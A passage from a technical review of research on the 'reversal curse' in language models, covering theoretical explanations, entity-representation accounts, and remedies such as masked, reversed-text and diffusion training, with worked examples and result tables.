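| Name of Bob | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Wife of Bob (not trained) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the right answer scores highest even though the model never trained on it. The best solution may have different scores, but the proof shows that the right reverse answer always scores highest. In a test with ten pairs, the trained weights had the predicted block structure. The model answered every reverse question correctly when trained with the identity statements, but without them its performance stayed at its starting level.

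The argument depends heavily on the assumption about opposite embeddings, which amounts to assuming that the model already represents "wife" as the inverse of "husband". The researchers defend this assumption by pointing to word embeddings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". A pretrained model may well have learned something similar about marriage, but it might not have done so for a rare or invented relation.

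### The sentences behind the 50% result

To test the method on a pretrained model, Ma and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. They used question-and-answer sentences of three kinds:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

Accuracy on the test question, "The wife of Bob is?", reached nearly 50%, compared with zero after training on forward sentences alone. A similar task with parents and children gave about the same result. The abstract by Ma and colleagues in the conference listing gives 40% instead. Both figures are far above the 1% expected from guessing among the hundred names.

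The researchers describe the added sentences as containing no information about the reverse direction. No sentence gives Bob's name and then requires the model to produce Alice's, and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't tell a reader whom Alice married. But that sentence does mention the inverse relation, and it trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of a man whom another sentence identifies as Bob. The model has practised the reverse step with a description in place of Bob's name, and it still has to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person.

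In the same paper, the researchers also tested the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", which does leave out the inverse relation. With this format, the model never learned to answer the reverse questions, and in around 60% of cases it said that the wife of Bob is Bob. The theory most directly describes the plain sentences, and they worked only in the one-layer model. The researchers prove that the two formats are equivalent in that model, but they have different effects in a pretrained model.

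The 50% is therefore a limited success. The model inferred something that no training sentence stated, which counts against the view that next-token prediction always needs to see the target before the source. But someone has to write a sentence with the inverse relation for every couple, which takes about as much work as writing "Bob's wife is Alice" and teaching the fact directly.

The result also depended on details that the theory leaves out. Accuracy was close to 100% when names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The model readily learned to copy names from the question, and early in training it answered almost every reverse question by repeating the husband's name.

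### Filling in links that aren't true

Preferring few patterns is different from reasoning logically. Huang and colleagues finetuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people. The training data included the city each person lived in, but included the language they spoke for only a fifth of them. The models correctly inferred the missing languages, and Llama 3 8B always ranked the right one first among ten candidates.

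The researchers also tried arbitrary pairings, such as people from one country all using the same programming language. Llama 3 extended these to new people too, but less reliably. On four such sets, it ranked an average of 0.6 to 1.2 candidates above the expected answer, compared with 4.5 for guessing. Living in a country is no reason to use a particular programming language, so the researchers count these inferences as hallucinations.

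The theory of the identity bridge avoids this danger by assuming that every wife has exactly one husband and every husband one wife. Many relations aren't one-to-one. If Alice works at the hospital, other people can work there too, so a model that treated Alice and the hospital as an exclusive pair would be wrong.

### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover models with one-token names, fixed embeddings and a single layer, trained only to predict the answer. Ma and colleagues also fix the attention, assume the problem has just one best solution, and prove their result for the limit of very long training. A full-size model has dozens of layers, learns its embeddings during training and predicts every token of texts that mention many related things. It may also represent an entity differently when reading it than when predicting it, and according to a rival explanation, this difference is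 the main cause of the reversal curse. The four-token calculation shows why one gradient step need not create a backward link, but it doesn't rule out a large network creating one in some other way.

Kim and colleagues found a case in which transformers did so. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), they trained 12-layer models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, the training data contained all 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For the other half, it left out the facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer from facts such as who was whose son.

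Every model trained with weight decay below 1.0 failed. At higher settings, some models reached near-perfect accuracy and others still failed, depending on the random seed. This fits the idea that training has to favour simple patterns over memorised links, since weight decay also pushes products of matrices towards a low nuclear norm. But weight decay alone can't be enough, because Zhu and colleagues used a strong setting in their 24-layer models and saw no reversal. The family data probably helped too, because it contained many connected facts about each person, and all the members of a family shared a surname, which narrowed the possible answers.

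To see what the successful models had learned, the researchers fitted a matrix for each relation to the hidden states s and o of two people:

score = sᵀ M o

The score should be high when o is, for example, the husband of s. In the middle layers of a successful model, these matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a matrix that worked for "wife". Unlike the similar bilinear model that can't reverse facts, this formula has a separate matrix for each relation and uses representations of people that training has shaped, so the same numbers can serve both directions.

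The researchers then edited the models to give one woman a new husband, and asked who his wife was and who her children's father was. Nearly all models learned the edit. Those that had passed the reversal test usually updated the related facts too, and those that had failed it almost never did. So when an edit works in only one direction, this reflects both how that model stores its facts and how the editing method works. The families were clean, artificial data, and the researchers haven't shown that large pretrained models store facts this way.

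## Whether a model represents an entity the same way when reading and predicting it

In the proofs of one-directional storage, each name has a single fixed vector. A full-size transformer has no such vector for a name like "Bob Lane". It combines several tokens into a representation of Bob when it reads the name, but has to predict those tokens from other text when it produces the name. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the reversal curse arises because transformers don't reliably represent Bob as the same person in both cases.

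The binding problem is an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience. Someone who sees a red square beside a blue circle perceives the red as belonging to the square, although the brain processes colour and shape partly separately. Similarly, a language model has to bind the tokens of a name into one entity and represent that entity the same way across different roles in a sentence.

### One symbol for each entity

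Wang and Sun first removed most of this difficulty. They represented each entity by a single symbol with its own trainable embedding, and trained standard transformers on facts about the entities. The training data stated many of the facts in both directions, and each entity belonged to six pairs. The models learned to answer reverse questions left out of the training data.

The researchers scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks the candidate answers by probability, and each question earns 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. For n questions with the right answers at ranks r₁, …, rₙ, the score is

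MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975. A model would score 0.81 if it ranked the right answer first on three questions out of four and fourth on the remaining one, and 0.975 if it ranked the right answer first on 19 questions out of 20 and second on the remaining one. Random ranking of 1,000 candidates would score about 0.007.

This measure gives more credit than exact match, because a model that always ranks the right answer second scores 0.5 instead of 0. But a wrong first choice earns at most 0.5, so a score of 0.81 means that the right answer came first on at least 62% of questions, and 0.975 means at least 95%. Even the lowest score therefore represents far more success than the near-zero results of the 2023 experiments.

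When names had several tokens, the same kind of training failed. The contrast suggests that a transformer can learn the concept of inverse relations, and that the problem is how it represents the entities. Ma and colleagues cite Wang and Sun among the research that treats the reversal curse as a fundamental failure of models trained by next-token prediction, but the result with single symbols is evidence against that description.

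Single-token names are not enough for a model to reverse facts, since the 24-layer transformers of Zhu and colleagues had them and still failed. A large number of two-way facts is not enough either, since Lampinen and colleagues' small transformer failed despite having many for each entity. The success with single symbols must depend on some combination of conditions, which could include the number of facts about each entity, the form of the names and the training settings.

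### The entity read and the entity predicted

The first cause that Wang and Sun propose is inconsistency. A transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name, because later layers need to know whom the text is about. It represents an entity in its upper layers when it is about to predict the name, because that is where it has worked out the answer. A forward fact and its reverse use these representations differently:

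| Sentence to complete | Representation used for reading | Representation used for predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Reed's husband is | Alice, in lower layers | Bob, in upper layers |
| Bob Lane's wife is | Bob, in lower layers | Alice, in upper layers |

The two rows have no representation in common. Training on the first sentence connects the model's representation of Alice when reading her name to its representation of Bob when predicting his. This helps with the second sentence only if the model's two representations of Alice match and its two representations of Bob match. Next-token prediction doesn't require this, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives the right token, and many different hidden states can make that probability high.

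Names with several tokens make a mismatch more likely. Just before "Bob Lane", the model only needs a hidden state that favours "Bob", because it can choose "Lane" at the next position. It never has to represent the whole name before writing it. When it reads the name, it can combine both tokens at the position of "Lane". Using a single symbol for the entity removes this difference, because the model then predicts the whole entity at once.

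Some evidence suggests that models can answer in both directions without matching representations. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that after masked training, a model could recall both a fact and its reverse, although their representations stayed far apart in its hidden layers. That training covered both directions. Matching representations matter more when a model has been trained in only one direction and has to infer the other.

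### Names that share tokens

The second proposed cause is entanglement. "Bob Lane" and "Bob Hill" share a token, so they activate some of the same neurons, and a training step that changes how the model represents one man also changes how it represents the other.

The size of this effect follows from the formula for a feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values. Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i when the model reads the name x, and let vᵢ be the value that the neuron adds to the output. Suppose the loss would fall if the output for x moved in the direction d. A gradient step of size η changes each value to

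vᵢ + η aᵢ(x) d

The output for another name, x′, then changes by

η [ a₁(x) a₁(x′) + a₂(x) a₂(x′) + … ] d

The sum in brackets measures how much the two names' activations overlap. If no neuron responds to both names, the sum is zero and the second name's representation doesn't change.

Suppose one neuron responds to "Bob", another to "Lane" and a third to "Hill", each with activation 1. Two more neurons respond to "Eve" and "Moss". All values start at zero, and the step size is 0.5. The first training step moves Bob Lane in the direction (1, 0), and the second moves Bob Hill in the direction (0, 1).

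| Name | Output after training on Bob Lane | Output after also training on Bob Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Lane | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Bob Hill | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Eve Moss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Training pushed the representations of the two Bobs in perpendicular directions, but they ended up pointing in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Eve Moss's representation did not move, because her name does not activate the neurons for either Bob.

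More training on both men can undo the mixing in this example, because the neurons for "Lane" and "Hill" can adjust until each output is exactly right. A model can therefore memorise its training facts despite the overlap. The harm falls on predictions that training doesn't cover, because the loss corrects interference only where it causes a wrong prediction. If no training sentence requires the model to start from Bob Lane and predict his wife, nothing corrects a representation of Bob that has drifted too far for the model to make that prediction.

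The calculation leaves out a lot, including the effects of depth. A network with several layers can develop neurons that respond to one person's whole name but not to other people called Bob. Each layer can also add its own interference, so extra depth might help or hurt. The explanation more clearly predicts that reversal will become harder as more people share each name token, as long as the shared tokens carry no information about who is related to whom.

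Sharing can help when it carries such information, as in Kim and colleagues' artificial families. An update that moves the representation of one family member also moves those of the relatives, who are the most likely answers to questions about that person.

### Predicting a representation

To address inconsistency, Wang and Sun turned to a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Designs of this kind train a model to predict the representation of a missing piece of data, whereas ordinary language models predict the tokens themselves. In general form, the loss for a fact is a distance between two vectors:

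L = distance( P("Alice Reed's husband is"), E("Bob Lane") )

E is the representation the model forms when it reads the name, and P is its prediction of E from the preceding text. A low loss means that P is close to E. Learning the forward fact then also affects the representation the model starts from when asked about Bob's wife.

A loss that only brought vectors together could be minimised by giving every entity the same representation, which would be useless. Such designs therefore also need to keep the representations of different entities apart, for example by penalising the model when its prediction is close to the wrong person's representation.

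With this design, Wang and Sun's model overcame the reversal curse on names. They describe it as the first to do so without specialised data augmentation, such as adding reversed copies of the training text, or non-causal masking, which lets a model use words that come after the one it has to predict. Its success therefore can't come from training on the missing direction in either of these ways.

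To reduce entanglement, Wang and Sun added memory layers, which improved their results further. A memory layer holds many key-value slots but uses only a few for each input, and a training step changes only the values in those few. If the model selected 32 slots at random from a million for each name, two names would share a slot only about once in a thousand cases, and the overlap in the update formula would almost always be zero. But the selection isn't random, and "Bob Lane" and "Bob Hill" could still share slots if it depended mainly on "Bob". The layers therefore help most when the model selects slots by the whole name.

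These gains support both proposed causes, but they don't show how much each contributes to the failure of ordinary transformers. Replacing names with single symbols both removes shared tokens and makes prediction simpler, so comparing symbols with names can't separate the two causes. Better tests would change only one thing. Giving each entity a name of several tokens that no other entity shares would remove the overlap but keep the gap between reading and predicting. Giving each single symbol unrelated vectors for reading and predicting would add a gap without adding overlap.

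The joint-embedding design also relies on information that ordinary text doesn't provide. Computing its loss requires specifying which tokens form an entity's name and which hidden state counts as the representation of that entity. The researcher can specify this for invented data with a fixed sentence form. On the web, names vary in length, a person may appear as "Bob", "Mr Lane" or "he", and many facts concern events or ideas with no name. A model trained without these specifications would have to identify entities itself, which is part of the problem that this design solves in advance. Wang and Sun acknowledge the difficulty and call for models that can learn such binding "with less human scaffolding".

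### Reversal without a new objective

In Kim and colleagues' family experiment, some models trained on next-token prediction succeeded even though names spanned several tokens, but only with weight decay of at least 1.0. Wang and Sun used 0.25, at which Kim and colleagues' models would probably fail too. The failure on names may therefore depend partly on how strongly training favours simple patterns.

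The family task was easier in some ways. A model could copy the shared family name from the question and only had to find the first name. The remaining facts also trained it to both read and predict most of the people involved. But the models that failed had the same advantages, so the shared names can't explain why others succeeded.

Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of describing how a model represents a relation. The first was a linear map from the hidden state of the person the model reads about to the final-layer state just before it names the answer. The second was a fixed vector that leads from one person to the other. The third was the bilinear score, with both people's hidden states taken from the last token of their names. In the successful model, the bilinear score did well and the other two stayed near or below chance. None of the three did well in the model that failed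 to reverse facts.

Multiplying the successful model's matrices for "husband" and "mother" produced a matrix that identified fathers, as expected, since a mother's husband is the father in these families. The comparison with the linear map is less informative, because the researchers estimated that map from ten examples per relation but fitted the bilinear matrices to 1,250 people. They also didn't measure whether the model represented a person the same way when reading and predicting them, so the experiment doesn't test inconsistency directly.

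Kim and colleagues' editing results fit the idea that lower layers assemble an entity for later use. When they edited the model to give a woman a new husband, related facts changed most reliably if they edited layers 1 to 4. The bilinear pattern was clearest in higher layers, 6 to 9. They suggest that an edit has to change the representation while the model is still forming it.

The identity bridge is a more direct way to connect reading and predicting. In a sentence such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model must read "Alice" and then predict the same name. If a missing connection between these two roles were the only obstacle, such sentences might be expected to remove it. They removed it in Ma and colleagues' one-layer model but not in their pretrained model.

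This is a weak test of inconsistency, because a transformer can copy a name from earlier in the text without matching its deeper representations. Models learn this kind of copying easily. When Zhu and colleagues trained transformers on seven-token sentences that stated a fact and then its reverse, the models completed new sentences of this form correctly, since they could copy both entities from earlier in the text.

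### Comparison with the proofs of one-directional storage

Zhu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues analyse models that fail to reverse facts even though neither inconsistency nor entanglement can be the cause. Each entity is one token, and the same vector represents it when the model reads it and when the model scores it as an answer. The vectors are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal, so training on one entity hardly affects another. The reversal curse therefore has at least one cause that Wang and Sun's explanation doesn't cover.

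The proofs do assume that a model stores a new fact in the weights that connect the entities, and can't store it in the entities' representations. The bilinear model of Zhu and colleagues has fixed embeddings. Their one-layer transformer has trainable embeddings, but the analysis merges these with the other weights into a single table and treats its entries as independent.

Learned embeddings allow another route. Suppose a model has a matrix M for "husband" and scores the statement that b is the husband of a as aᵀMb. Suppose also that it has learned from couples stated in both orders that the matrix for "wife" is M with its rows and columns swapped, written Mᵀ. The score for a being the wife of b is then

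bᵀMᵀa = aᵀMb

The two scores are the same number, so anything that raises one by changing a or b also raises the other.

For example, suppose M has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Alice's vector is (1, 0), Carol's is (0, 1), and Bob's starts at (0, 0), so every score is zero. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" moves Bob's vector in the direction Mᵀa, which is (0, 1). After a step of size 1, the forward score is 1. Alice now also scores 1 as Bob's wife, and Carol scores 0, although the model never trained on that question. If Bob's vector were fixed, training could learn the fact only by changing M, and the separate matrix for "wife" would not change.

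This example shows one way Wang and Sun's models might reverse facts, and it resembles the structure that Kim and colleagues found. It doesn't establish that the models with single symbols work this way. Facts in both orders could help in the example because the model learns from them how the two relations correspond. They might not help in the bilinear model of Zhu and colleagues, because each such fact changes little there beyond its own part of the table.

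The three cases differ as follows:

| Case | Embeddings | Pairs per entity | Missing reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by Zhu and colleagues for the bilinear model | Fixed | 1 | Not learned |
| Their 24-layer transformers | Learned | 1 | Not learned |
| Wang and Sun's transformers with single symbols | Learned | 6 | Mostly learned |

The middle row shows that learned embeddings and greater depth aren't sufficient. Zhu and colleagues trained one of these models, then gave it a single entity and measured the score it assigned to that entity's partner, which was high in every trained direction and close to zero in the untrained ones. They also found that the embeddings of different entities stayed nearly orthogonal, but this doesn't show where the model stored its facts. In the example above, the vectors for Alice and Bob are orthogonal after training, and the model can still answer the reverse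 question.

The number of pairs per entity may matter more. When a pair appeared in only one order, its second entity occurred nowhere else in Zhu and colleagues' training data, so the model had to predict that entity but never had to predict anything from it. An entity with six pairs can be the starting point in some facts and the answer in others, so training may favor a representation that works in both roles. No one has tested this by changing only the number of pairs.

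Longer training is a less likely explanation. The bound for the bilinear model holds at every point in training, so training it longer can't help. But no proof covers the 24-layer transformers, and their training stopped after 3,000 passes. They might have improved later, as models did in the grokking experiments on two-hop questions.

The two accounts are therefore mathematically compatible, but they differ on how far the failure extends. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model might need to see B follow A in the same training text before it can predict B from A. The results with single symbols and with artificial families are counterexamples. Wang and Sun's two causes can't be necessary for the reversal curse, since it also occurs in models with neither.

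The 2023 experiments with invented celebrities can't distinguish between the two explanations. Each celebrity had a name several tokens long and appeared in only one fact, which linked the name to a description. Both explanations predict that a model finetuned on such facts will fail to reverse them.

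## Training models to predict text in more than one order

The proofs about one-directional storage and the experiments on how transformers represent names mostly concern models trained by next-token prediction. Training models to predict text in other orders too is a more direct test of whether that objective causes the reversal curse. Kitouni and colleagues did this in *The Factorization Curse* (2024), where they argue that next-token prediction trains a model on only one of the many orders in which it could compute the probability of a text.

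### The two-token case

The chain rule of probability allows the probability of a text to be written as a product in any order. For a text of two tokens,

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

The subscripts give each token's position in the text, so p(x₁ | x₂) is the probability a model assigns to the first token given only the second. A text of n tokens can be predicted in n! orders, or 5,040 for the seven tokens of "The capital of Peru is Lima."

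Multiplying the true conditional probabilities of a text's tokens gives the same product in every prediction order. A model's probabilities may not, because it computes p(x₂ | x₁) and p(x₁ | x₂) from different inputs. Suppose the training data consists of 100 equally common texts, each a country followed by its capital. After perfect left-to-right training, the model gives "Peru" a probability of 0.01 as the first token and "Lima" a probability of 1 after "Peru". The product, 0.01, is the correct probability of the text.

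The other order uses p(Peru | Lima), which should be 1, but left-to-right training never adjusts this probability. Even if the model correctly assigns a 1% probability to "Lima" coming second, an even guess among the hundred countries makes the product 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low. Kitouni and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the factorization curse, because each way of writing the product is a factorization.

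The forward probabilities do determine the missing one. By Bayes' rule,

p(Peru | Lima) = p(Peru) p(Lima | Peru) / Σ_c p(c) p(Lima | c)

where c runs over all the countries. The numerator and the sum both equal 0.01, so the result is 1. But the sum requires a separate forward prediction for every country. GPT-4 could search for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son in a similar way by writing out the candidates. Nothing in left-to-right training makes a model do it within a single prediction.

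### Hiding tokens at a random rate

One remedy is to average the loss over all the orders. With two tokens, this gives

L = −½ [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂) ]

The last term trains the missing direction. Longer texts have too many orders to go through, but masked training can produce the same average. For each text, the researchers draw a rate r at random between 0 and 1, hide each token with probability r, and train the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The loss is the average over many draws of

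−(1/r) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum covers the hidden tokens. In the two-token case, this procedure hides both tokens with probability r² and hides only the first, or only the second, with probability r(1 − r). Dividing by r and averaging over all rates gives each of the four terms a weight of one half, as in the formula above.

BERT, a masked model that Google released in 2018, selects a fixed 15% of tokens for prediction. At that rate, all three tokens of a three-token name are hidden together in only about 0.3% of cases (0.15³). When only some of them are hidden, the visible ones help the model guess the rest. If the rate r is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all three are hidden in 25% of cases, the average of r³. A model trained at a fixed low rate also gets no practice at producing a long answer from little visible text.

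### Results on invented facts and on Wikipedia

Kitouni and colleagues first tested retrieval using pairs of keys and values made of arbitrary tokens, with no token appearing in more than one pair. They trained models on every pair and on some of the questions, which asked for a key's value or a value's key, then tested them on the remaining questions. They also trained models on biographies of 10,000 people from the invented-biography dataset and asked for a person's full name given only their birth date.

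| Training | Value from key | Key from value | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus copies with the tokens reversed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Masked at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Masked at a random rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The fixed-rate results agree with those that led Allen-Zhu and Li to dismiss masked training, but the random-rate results show that not all masked training has this problem. The 68% score was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. If the dates came from the same 67,200 possibilities as in the original dataset, some people share a birth date, so the best possible score is about 93%.

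A model that learns to swap entities might also wrongly reverse statements such as "Alice likes Bob". Kitouni and colleagues therefore built chains of three entities, A → B → C, in which the right answer about B is C in the forward direction and A in the backward direction. The model trained with a random masking rate answered every question correctly in both directions.

Results on real text were much weaker. The WikiReversal test uses Wikipedia passages, such as one stating that the Italian financier Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino. A forward question asks where Magliani was born, and a backward question asks who was born in Laurino. The researchers trained the models on all the passages and 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, a small left-to-right model scored 14% forward and 4.3% backward, while a masked model of the same size scored 11% and 7.9%. Masking narrowed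 the gap partly by lowering the forward score. Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained model, scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward after finetuning, but its backward score was about the same before finetuning.

In another version, the researchers split the forward and backward questions into training and test sets separately, so a model often trained on one question about a fact and was tested on the other. The masked model scored 66% on forward questions and 46% on backward questions, compared with 28% and 6.2% for the left-to-right model. A model with masked training therefore seems to reverse a short question and its answer much more easily than a fact inside a passage.

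### Why reversed text must keep names whole

A simpler approach keeps next-token prediction and adds a reversed copy of each text. As the table above shows, reversing the tokens one by one didn't help. To see why, suppose a training text gives the name "Uriah Hawthorne" and then a description, D. The three rows below show what the model learns to predict from each arrangement.

| Training text | Predictions of the name |
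|---|---|
| Uriah Hawthorne D | "Uriah" at the start, then "Hawthorne" after "Uriah" |
| D Hawthorne Uriah | "Hawthorne" after D, then "Uriah" after "D Hawthorne" |
| D Uriah Hawthorne | "Uriah" after D, then "Hawthorne" after "D Uriah" |

In a reverse question, the model is given D and has to begin its answer with "Uriah". Neither the original text nor its token-by-token reversal trains the model to predict "Uriah" after D. Only the last arrangement does, because it reverses the sentence but keeps the words of the name in their usual order.

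In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested reverse training on arbitrary names of different lengths. With word-by-word reversal, accuracy on reverse questions was 95.8% for two-word names, 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. So a model can learn to reverse the word order of a short name, although Kitouni and colleagues' models failed to do so on a similar task. When the reversed copies kept the words of each name in their original order, accuracy was 100% at every length.

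Finding every name in a large corpus requires a separate name-detection model. The researchers therefore also tried cutting each text into segments of random length and reversing the order of the segments, while keeping the word order within each one. They made new cuts each time a text was used in training, so a name that was split once might stay whole the next time. This worked if the segments could be at least as long as the names. For five-word names, accuracy was 22.7% with segments of up to two words and 100% with segments of up to five.

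The invented biographies show how closely a model's answers follow the order of the reversed text. These results are for 100,000 people.

| Reversed copy | Full name from six attributes | Last name only, from six attributes | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Names kept whole | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Random segments | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

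The model trained with whole names could write almost anyone's full name but couldn't give the last name alone, because it had always written the first name before it. The word-by-word model could give the last name but not the full name. Neither could name a person from the birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Masking at a random rate hides different parts of a biography each time, and sometimes leaves little besides the birth date visible. This probably explains why Kitouni and colleagues reached 68% on naming people from their birth dates, though their dataset was a tenth of the size.

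### The cost of reverse training

Adding a reversed copy of the training text doubles the number of training tokens. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of ordinary text and a reversed copy of the same text. To account for the extra computation, they compared these models with one trained on only the trillion ordinary tokens and another trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, which took as much computation as reverse training.

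With random segments, the reverse-trained model averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks. A standard model trained on the same text scored 47.5%, and one trained with the same amount of computation on more text scored 49.4%. Reverse training therefore helps a developer who has run out of text, but if new text is available, training on that instead gives a score slightly more than half a point higher. The reverse-trained models could also write the beginning of a text when given its continuation.

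The gains on real reverse questions were small in absolute terms. Given ten attempts to name a celebrity from a parent, the baseline model trained with equal computation succeeded 3.9% of the time. The model trained with random segments reached 6.6%. A model trained on text reversed mostly word by word, with names kept whole in only 5% of the reversed text, reached 10.4%.

Finetuning gave much larger gains. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on facts about invented celebrities. For name-first facts, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 89.7% when the reversed copies kept names whole, and to 99.0% when they kept random segments whole. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for the description, accuracy was 4.0% with ordinary finetuning, 6.0% with whole names and 70.0% with random segments. A name detector doesn't mark a description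 as one unit, so the reversed copy scrambles words that the model must produce in order. Random segments of up to 25 tokens often keep a description intact.

### Masked diffusion language models

Developers have since used masking at a random rate to train full-size models, called masked diffusion language models. To write a reply, the model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and predicts all of them at once. It keeps its most confident predictions, blanks out the others and repeats this until no blanks remain.

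In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, LLaDA, on 2.3 trillion tokens. They gave it a line of a poem and asked for the next or previous line. LLaDA got 48.8% of next lines and 42.4% of previous lines right, while GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's gap between the two tasks was smaller mostly because it did worse than GPT-4o on next lines, but it also did better on previous lines.

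Diffusion models have improved since then. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled them to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a new 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, versus 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024. After instruction training, it scored 67.1% on a partly different set, versus 77.1% for Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute this gap largely to Qwen2.5's additional reinforcement learning. So training in many orders no longer has to produce a much weaker model, at least at this size.

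### Why filling a blank before B helps with a blank after B

The factorization argument is incomplete. Masked training on "A is B" sometimes hides A, so the model learns to complete "____ is B", but a reverse question has the form "B is ____". Kitouni and colleagues assume that such differences generally don't matter. Jeon and colleagues point out that the objective does not by itself connect the two forms, so a model could learn to fill a blank before B without being able to fill one after it.

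Jeon and colleagues propose that the connection lies in the transformer's architecture. In their one-layer model, the logit of A at the blank is

z(A) = Σₖ αₖ Y(A, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, and αₖ is the attention weight from the blank to that position. Y(A, B) is a learned measure of how strongly B supports A as the missing token. In most current language models, a token's position affects how much attention it receives but isn't added to the information it passes on. The same Y(A, B) therefore applies whether B comes before or after the blank.

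Training on "____ is B" raises Y(A, B). Suppose Y(A, B) reaches 4, and the attention weight from the blank to B is 0.8 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse order. Then B adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to the logit of A in the trained order and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in the reverse order. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) and leaves Y(A, B) unchanged.

The researchers prove that a small enough training step on these shared numbers in the forward order also lowers the reverse loss. They also show that B's attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated, though for the most common position encoding this result relies on idealised assumptions about the model's vectors.

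A test of the theory used one-layer masked models trained on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The models differed only in how they encoded position. In sequences of ten tokens, all of them scored at least 98% in the trained order. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% when the models added a position vector to each token, which mixes position into the information passed on from that token. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding, the usual method in current models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0% in reverse.

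These pairs have no meaning, so a model can succeed by always naming a letter's partner. The result doesn't show whether a model with ALiBi would wrongly reverse "Alice likes Bob". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means.

They also finetuned larger models on facts stated in only one order. One dataset stated parent-child relationships with the parent first, and another, T-REx, covered many kinds of relationships.

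| Model | Parents, forward | Parents, reverse | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (masked) | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (masked) | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (left to right) | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (left to right) | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream began as a left-to-right model before its developers converted it, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that some of its earlier bias may remain.

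### Separating the objective from the architecture

Masked and left-to-right models usually differ in more than their objective. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two while holding almost everything else constant. Even there, the masked models can attend to text on both sides of a token, whereas the left-to-right models can attend only to earlier text.

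Lv and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training objective in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They finetuned GLM, which was pretrained to fill in blanks but also supports next-token prediction, on name-first facts about the invented celebrities from 2023. With next-token prediction, both sizes of GLM scored 0% on reverse questions. With blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter version 74%. The pretrained weights were the same in each comparison, so the finetuning method made the difference, although it changed which tokens the model could attend to as well as the objective. Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results using one architecture for all their objectives.

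GLM's failure with next-token prediction also shows that pretraining a model to fill in blanks doesn't prevent the reversal curse for facts it learns later. A developer who finetunes such a model with next-token prediction should expect the curse to affect the new facts.

Nor does a model need to attend in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model, on texts that contained each fact twice, first with parts blanked out and then intact. For a fact written "A > B", one such text is

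____ > B, A > B

The loss covers only the intact copy. When the model predicts A in that copy, B is already in its context. This method keeps next-token prediction but puts the target before the source, much as reversed text does.

Jeon and colleagues raised reverse accuracy from 11.5% to 99.8% by changing the position encodings while keeping the training objective the same. The objective trains a model to predict A from B, and the architecture affects how far that training carries over to a question with a different layout.

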